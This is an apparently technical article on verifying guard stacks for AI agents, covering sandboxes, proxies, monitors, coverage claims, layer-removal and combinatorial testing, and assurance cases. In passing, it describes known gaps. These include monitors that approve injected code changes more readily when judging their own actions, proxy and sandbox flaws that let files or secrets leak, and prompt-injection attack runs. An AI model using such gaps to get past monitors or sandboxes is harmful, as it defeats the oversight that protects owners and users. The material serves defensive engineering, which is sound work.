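The model itself is one possible shared cause. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models often rate an action they have just taken as less risky than the same action presented without that history. In one setting, this made a monitor five times as likely to approve a code change that followed a prompt injection. The bias was weaker when another model or a person had taken the action, which is a reason not to let an agent review its own work in the same conversation.

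The policy text can be another shared cause. If it doesn't mention uploads to someone else's account, rules compiled from it and a model instructed to apply it may both allow them. Their agreement is then no evidence that such uploads are acceptable.

Guard layers described as independent can still share faults. The *Sandboxing Overview* for Scarab-Runtime, a system for sandboxing agents, describes five "independent" mechanisms and states that a bypass of one does not compromise the others. But one module generates all the kernel profiles from a single manifest, the file that lists what the agent may do, and one trusted background program applies them. If the manifest grants too much network access, both the file-and-network profile and the packet filter inherit the mistake. A bug in the module could also affect several layers at once.

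Generating everything from one file makes it easier to keep the layers consistent. But the same documentation has a table that lists, for each threat, exactly one layer as the "sole layer enforcing this restriction". By that table, no threat has a second layer behind the first, so there are no miss rates to multiply. The mechanisms protect against different things, so an owner should count one layer per threat.

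### Three defensible ways to count a monitor

The safest option is to count the monitor as no guarantee. The owner keeps it running but leaves it out of any proof that the stack has no gaps. This is the right choice when an attacker can choose the action and the harm would be permanent.

An owner can also count the monitor as a measured reduction, using its results on actions that the other layers let through. In Yang's test, the rules allowed 75 of the 560 harmful actions, and Claude Opus allowed seven of those 75. The combined miss rate was therefore 1.3%, with an upper limit of about 2.3% at 95% confidence for actions like those in the test. With any such figure, the owner should record the model version, the prompt, the false alarms, and any failures to reach a verdict, like those of SafeAgents' judge. The owner should measure again when any layer changes.

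A monitor's miss rate also depends on whether referrals to a person count as catches. One of Yang's models sent 47 of the 560 harmful actions for human review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those count as caught and 9.8% if they don't. The lower figure is justified only if the agent can't take the action until somebody has reviewed it.

Finally, a monitor can count as a detector, which alerts people but isn't relied on to block the action. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, recommends blocking during a run when a rule is clear and mistakes are hard to undo, and later review when the decision needs human judgement or the action can be corrected. A detector's value therefore depends on how soon somebody responds and what they can still repair. If the agent damages a file, a quick alert lets the owner restore it from a backup. The owner can also replace a password the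 agent has disclosed, but can't retrieve a customer list that has already reached a stranger's server.

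## How can a coverage claim for the whole stack be written and checked?

A coverage claim states that a given stack checks or prevents every action in a stated set, under stated assumptions. It combines evidence about parts of the stack, such as path inventories, solver proofs and measured miss rates, into a claim about the whole. "Our agent runs in a sandbox and can't leak secrets" isn't a coverage claim, because it doesn't specify which routes or settings it covers, and nobody could tell what observation would prove it wrong.

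### Three claims that people run together

Somebody who says that a stack "covers" uploads may mean that every upload meets a check, that the rules refuse every forbidden upload, or that the software actually applies those rules. These can fail separately:

| Claim | A known failure | Evidence the owner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Every path meets a check | A sandbox entry that denies reads doesn't affect Claude Code's built-in read tool | An inventory of paths, and a record of effects from outside the guards |
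| The rules are right | Claude Cowork's proxy let a user's files go to an attacker's account at an approved service | A list of required and forbidden effects to compare with the rules |
| The enforcement works | Anthropic's sandbox-runtime left the network open when the list of allowed domains was empty | Tests on the running system |

If a forbidden upload gets through in a test, at least one of the three claims is false, but the test alone doesn't show which. The repair depends on which one it is, because stricter proxy rules don't help if the upload never reached the proxy, and adding a second proxy with the same rules doesn't help if those rules approve the upload.

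### What the owner writes down

A coverage claim needs six parts:

- the effects it covers, both required and forbidden
- the paths it considers
- the exact configuration, with software versions
- the assumptions
- the evidence for each part
- the result that would refute it

Let A(c) be the allow set of the stack under configuration c, F the forbidden effects, R the required effects and H the assumptions. The claim is then

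if H holds, A(c) ∩ F = ∅ and R ⊆ A(c)

A single forbidden effect that gets through, or a single required effect that the stack blocks, refutes the claim, but only if the stack was running configuration c and the claim's assumptions held at the time. If somebody had already changed a rule, the claim was void because it no longer described the running stack.

The distinction does not help people whose data has leaked. An owner could also abuse it by adding so many assumptions that nothing could refute the claim. Each assumption should therefore come with a way to detect when it fails.

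### Eight steps, and what each can miss

1. **List the required and forbidden effects.** The list may omit something nobody thought of, such as an upload to a stranger's account at a trusted service.
2. **List the paths.** Even an inventory like guardscope's may omit a route specific to the stack, such as a backup program that copies the agent's workspace.
3. **Extract the live configuration.** The owner should read the rules from the running system, because managed settings, attached credentials or an operator's approval may have changed what the policy file alone would allow. This misses any change that somebody makes and reverses between two readings.
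4. **Compute the combined allow set.** A table is enough for a few requests, and a solver can handle more. Either will give a wrong answer without warning if the model of a layer is wrong.
5. **Test the model against the running system.** The owner sends harmless requests just inside and just outside each rule's limits and compares the results with the model's predictions. An unexpected refusal matters too, because it shows that the model is wrong. Ordinary tests miss conditions they don't create, such as a crashed scanner.
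6. **Switch off one layer at a time.** This shows what each layer contributes, but it can miss protection that two layers both provide.
7. **Record effects independently of the guards' logs.** The record misses channels that nobody is watching.
8. **Repeat after every change.** Changes that nobody notices don't trigger a repeat.

For step 3, Toyoda and colleagues use digests, which are codes computed from the software's contents, to identify the harness, control, workload and sensor in each guardscope run. A version name is less reliable because somebody can attach the same name to different contents. Singh and Srinivasa likewise note that their language model's name doesn't permanently identify one set of weights. They also inspected all 410 containers in their two main experiments before and after use to confirm that each had the expected image, files and network.

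### Switching off one layer at a time

Let A be the stack's allow set and A₋ᵢ the allow set without layer i. What the layer blocks that nothing else does is

A₋ᵢ − A

The 12-request example with git and curl shows how this works. Its harness allows only git, its proxy allows only the repository and the registry, and its scanner blocks secrets but can't read git traffic. If the scanner lets unreadable traffic through and there is no mediator, four requests pass, including two forbidden ones. Switching off layers adds these requests:

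| Switched off | Additional requests that pass | Forbidden ones among them |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | 2 | 0 |
| Proxy | 2 | 2 |
| Scanner | 0 | 0 |
| Harness and scanner | 4 | 2 |
| All three | 8 | 6 |

The harness and the scanner both block curl requests that carry secrets, so those requests get through only when both layers are off. Removing one layer at a time doesn't reveal this overlap, so only the proxy seems to prevent anything forbidden, and the scanner seems useless. An owner who removed the harness and the scanner because of those tests would open two more gaps.

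Removing pairs of layers as well would reveal this. A six-layer stack has six single removals and 15 pairs, which is manageable if a script runs the tests. The tests should run on a copy of the stack with fake secrets and local servers, since some of them remove protection.

A host mediator adds a path, so the calculation is reversed. Removing the mediator shrinks the allow set, and the deliveries that are no longer allowed are the ones that depend on the mediator.

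A removal test is informative only if the forbidden effect happens when all the layers are off. In Singh and Srinivasa's test of SafeAgents and OpenShell, one attack tried to write to a protected file through an alias. The file changed when SafeAgents was the only guard but not when OpenShell's restrictive policy was on, so OpenShell provided that protection. Another attack, a direct write to a protected file, failed even without restrictions, so its zero harm count in the other configurations is no evidence that any layer blocked it. Scripted requests avoid this problem because the result doesn't depend on whether a model follows planted text.

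None of the tested configurations combined OpenShell and the mediator without SafeAgents, so the results don't show what SafeAgents contributes once the mediator has opened a route.

### Recording what actually happened

Singh and Srinivasa's scoring procedure for this test returns "harm", "no harm" or "missing". The result is "missing" if the run failed, a guard malfunctioned, or a server log or file record is absent. Scoring missing records as "no harm" would treat a lack of evidence as safety, much as a guard that fails open allows actions it couldn't check.

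A result of "harm" provably always corresponds to something in the records: a secret in a delivered request, contact with the unauthorised server or a change to a protected file. A result of "no harm" is weaker because it can't rule out traffic to servers that the researchers didn't run, secrets in request headers, file changes that the agent reversed before the final check, or encodings that the detector doesn't recognise. In the main experiments, the servers also kept at most 64 kibibytes of each request body.

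An owner can reduce these blind spots by recording whole requests and monitoring file changes throughout the run. The claim should list any remaining blind spots next to the evidence they weaken.

### How many configurations should an owner test?

The claim concerns a single configuration, so its main tests should use that one. But the owner also needs to know whether the model predicts other configurations correctly, since the next change will produce one. Ten settings with three values each have

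3¹⁰ = 59,049

combinations, far too many to try. Combinatorial testing uses a much smaller set of tests, called a covering array, in which every combination of values for any two settings occurs at least once.

NIST, the US government's standards institute, gives an example with four settings of two values each. All combinations would take 16 tests, but five are enough to cover every pair. Applied to an agent's stack, the five tests could be:

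| Test | Allowed domains | Rule mode | Mediator | Payload scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Audit | Off | Off |
| 2 | None | Enforce | On | On |
| 3 | One | Audit | On | On |
| 4 | One | Enforce | Off | On |
| 5 | One | Enforce | On | Off |

In any two columns, all four combinations of values appear.

Ten settings that each take one of three values form 45 pairs. Each pair has nine combinations of values, which makes 405 combinations to cover. One test covers 45 of them, so at least nine tests are necessary. The smallest set that covers all 405 has 14 tests, according to *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019).

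These 14 tests would find any fault that depends on one or two settings, if the test requests trigger it and the owner knows the correct results. They could easily miss a fault that depends on three, because they cover at most 1,680 of the 3,240 combinations of values for three settings. A set of 45 tests covers them all. Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010), in *Covering and radius-covering arrays*, found such a set for 12 settings, and an owner with ten can use it by ignoring two columns.

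Records of past failures support testing small combinations. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two factors caused most of the software failures studied, and that all or nearly all involved no more than six. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that in one web server, a single value caused roughly 40% of failures, combinations of two caused another 30%, and three or fewer values caused almost 90% in total.

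Those faults were in ordinary software, which may be a poor guide to an agent's stack. An attacker can look for a rare combination, and some known interactions need three conditions. For example, Claude Code reruns a command outside its sandbox only if an allow rule covers the command, a setting permits such reruns, and the command fails inside the sandbox. NIST recommends covering combinations of four to six factors for strong assurance, but doesn't promise that this finds every defect. For ten settings with three values each, covering every combination of six settings would take at least 3⁶ = 729 tests.

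Each configuration also needs a full set of requests, so 14 configurations with the 12 requests from the git and curl example make 168 checks. If two settings can't occur together, the owner needs a set of tests designed around that restriction, because deleting a test that combines them may also remove the only test of some other pair of settings.

### Which rules did the tests exercise?

A large number of tests can still leave most of a configuration untested. Network engineers have tools that measure this, and their findings are a reason not to judge a guard stack by how many tests it passes.

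*Test Coverage Metrics for the Network* (Xu, Beckett and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical data centre with two routers that connect it to the outside. The tests confirm that every part of the data centre can reach the outside, but all of that traffic goes through the first router. The second router has a faulty route that no test uses, so every test passes, yet the whole data centre loses its connection when the first router fails.

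The Yardstick tool reports which devices, connections and forwarding rules a network's tests exercised. In a regional network of Microsoft's Azure cloud, the existing tests exercised nearly every router but hardly any of the individual rules. Engineers used the reports to write two new tests, and within a month coverage had risen by 89% for rules and 17% for network interfaces.

The new tests found no bugs that an older test hadn't also found. Xu and colleagues reasonably argue that future bugs may be harder to find, but the case study shows only that coverage improved, not that the network became safer. Yardstick also revealed a group of untested rules that the engineers couldn't yet test, because nobody had specified which routes to expect. An agent's owner who has no list of forbidden effects has a similar problem.

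The coverage figure also depends on what is counted. When Yardstick weighted each rule by the number of addresses it handles, coverage looked high even before the new tests, because one default rule handles most addresses. Likewise, an owner who counts requests may find that the tests cover nearly all normal traffic but none of the exceptions.

NetCov, a later tool, traces tested behaviour back to the lines of configuration that produced it. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Test Coverage for Network Configurations*, tried it on Internet2, a US research network:

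| Tests | Configuration lines covered |
|---|---|
| Three tests from earlier research | 26% |
| The same, plus three tests written with NetCov's help | 43% |
| Hypothetical test of every forwarding rule in use | 41% |

One policy had five clauses that each rejected a different kind of bad route, but the original tests exercised only one. Another 27.9% of all lines could never take effect, for example because they defined a policy that nothing used.

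The last row of the table is the most relevant to agents. Testing everything the network was currently doing left 59% of the lines untested, partly because some lines matter only after a failure or when an unusual message arrives. OpenShell's restrictive fallback policy also matters only after a failure, so the owner has to supply a broken policy file to test it.

These percentages have limits. NetCov left out about a third of Internet2's configuration, including login settings and IPv6, the newer internet addressing system. The researchers also had to approximate the network's state from public routing data.

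The owner of an agent's stack could record which rule in each layer decided each test request. A rule that never appears in the record is either untested or unable to take effect. The record wouldn't show whether a rule is right, since a test that expects the wrong result still exercises the rule.

### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

The owner now has proofs, test results and assumptions, but still has to combine them. Many engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power solve the same problem with an assurance case, a written argument that splits a main claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence or a stated assumption. At every split, the author has to explain why the smaller claims together imply the larger one. For layers with contracts, the contracts' assumptions and guarantees provide much of that explanation.

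An assurance case should also record reasons for doubt, often called defeaters. For the agent that uploads reports, they might include:

| What the doubt is about | Doubt | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | A background process may have another way to reach the network | Try to connect from such a process |
| The evidence | The detector may miss an encoded secret | Compare every delivered message with the permitted ones |
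| The reasoning | The proof covers the mediator's written procedure, but its program may differ | Run the same generated requests through both |

The author marks each doubt as open, answered or accepted. An answered doubt stays in the document with its evidence, so that nobody later deletes the test that supports the answer. An accepted doubt needs the name of the person who accepted the risk and a date for reconsidering it.

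Singh and Srinivasa publish a simpler record, a table of eight claims with the evidence and limits of each. For example, the entry for the mediator that delivers only fixed messages and tolerates different line breaks lists its good results next to the small number of runs. The table is a good model for an owner with little time, but it lacks an argument connecting the claims.

People usually write an assurance case to get a system approved, so they may collect only favourable evidence. Someone who doesn't need the approval should look for further reasons to doubt the case.

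### A complete claim for the agent that uploads reports

Suppose an owner adopts a mediator of that kind and runs the agent's commands in a container without network access. The full claim could be:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent can't send data off the machine except as a permitted message to the ingestion service, and can't change a protected file. The stack lets every permitted message through |
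| Effects outside the claim | What the service does with a message, what the user does with the agent's replies, and information that the agent conveys through its choice or timing of messages |
| Paths | Commands and every process they start, the harness's file tools, the upload tool and mediator, and the connection to the model |
| Configuration | Digests of the container image, harness, mediator, model and list of permitted messages; kernel version; all active permission rules; network and file settings of the container |
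| Assumptions | The kernel keeps the container isolated; the agent can't change the configuration; the model runs on the same machine and sends nothing out; no other program sends or runs the agent's files; the permitted messages contain no secret |
| Evidence | A proof that the mediator's procedure accepts only permitted messages; a comparison of its program with that procedure; scripted requests on every path; layer-removal tests; delivered messages and file hashes |
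| Refuted by | Any other data from the agent leaving the machine, a changed protected file, or a refused permitted message, while the configuration and assumptions hold |

The argument for the claim is:

1. The agent's commands, everything they start and the harness's file tools all run in the container, which has no network access.
2. The model runs on the same machine and sends nothing out.
3. No other program sends the agent's files, so data can leave only through the mediator.
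4. The mediator accepts only permitted messages and forwards its own standard version of each, so nothing else leaves.
5. The container mounts the protected files read-only, and no program outside it runs the agent's files, so the agent can't change the protected ones.
6. The harness allows the upload tool, and the mediator accepts every permitted message, so the stack blocks none of them.

The claim is only that the stack will let the messages through if the agent sends them. An agent may run out of steps before it tries, and no guard setting would fix that.

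The coverage claim depends mostly on the closed routes and the proof, because a few attack runs without harm add little evidence. Singh and Srinivasa calculate that seeing no harm in two runs is compatible with a true harm rate of up to 78%.

### One change that voids the claim

Suppose the team wants the agent to write reports in its own words, so somebody replaces the list of permitted messages with a rule that forwards anything addressed to the ingestion service. The claim is then void because the configuration no longer matches it. Step 4 of the argument also fails because the agent can attach a secret to a report, which means the stack has a gap.

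The new rule adds no path, the container has the same settings, the protected files remain read-only and every permitted message still arrives. A team that repeated only its harmless tests would see them all pass. A change-impact query would expose the problem by returning a message that the new rule allows and the old one refused, such as a report with a password in it. Repeating the attack tests would probably expose it too, judging by Singh and Srinivasa's results with a mediator that had no payload rule.

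The team can keep free-text reports if it changes its claim. It could claim only that data goes nowhere except the ingestion service, but that claim would still permit the leak. Or it could keep the secret out of the container, so the agent can't attach it, and base the new claim on that.

Configuration drift occurs when a running system gradually departs from its recorded configuration. In an agent's stack, this can happen when an operator approves a server during a run, a harness updates itself, or a vendor replaces a model but keeps its name. A kernel update can also remove a layer without any change to the rules, because a control like ActPlane may not load on the new kernel.

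An owner can detect much of this by comparing the live configuration with the recorded digests before each run and periodically during it. If they differ, the safest response is to stop the agent until somebody has checked the change. An alert may be enough if the agent can't do permanent harm. The comparison won't reveal a new backup program on the host or a change at the ingestion service, so the claim should also have an expiry date.

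Azure's engineers check major network changes before making them. Xu and colleagues describe how software computes the forwarding rules a change would produce, which are then tested. Operators review any failures, because a fault in the simulation can also cause a test to fail. Owners of agent stacks could test proposed policy changes in the same way. An edit that only removes permissions may need only the tests of required effects, provided that no layer treats a refused action as completed. An edit that adds a permission or a path also needs the attack tests. A software update needs both kinds of test, because it may change how a layer applies rules that nobody has edited.
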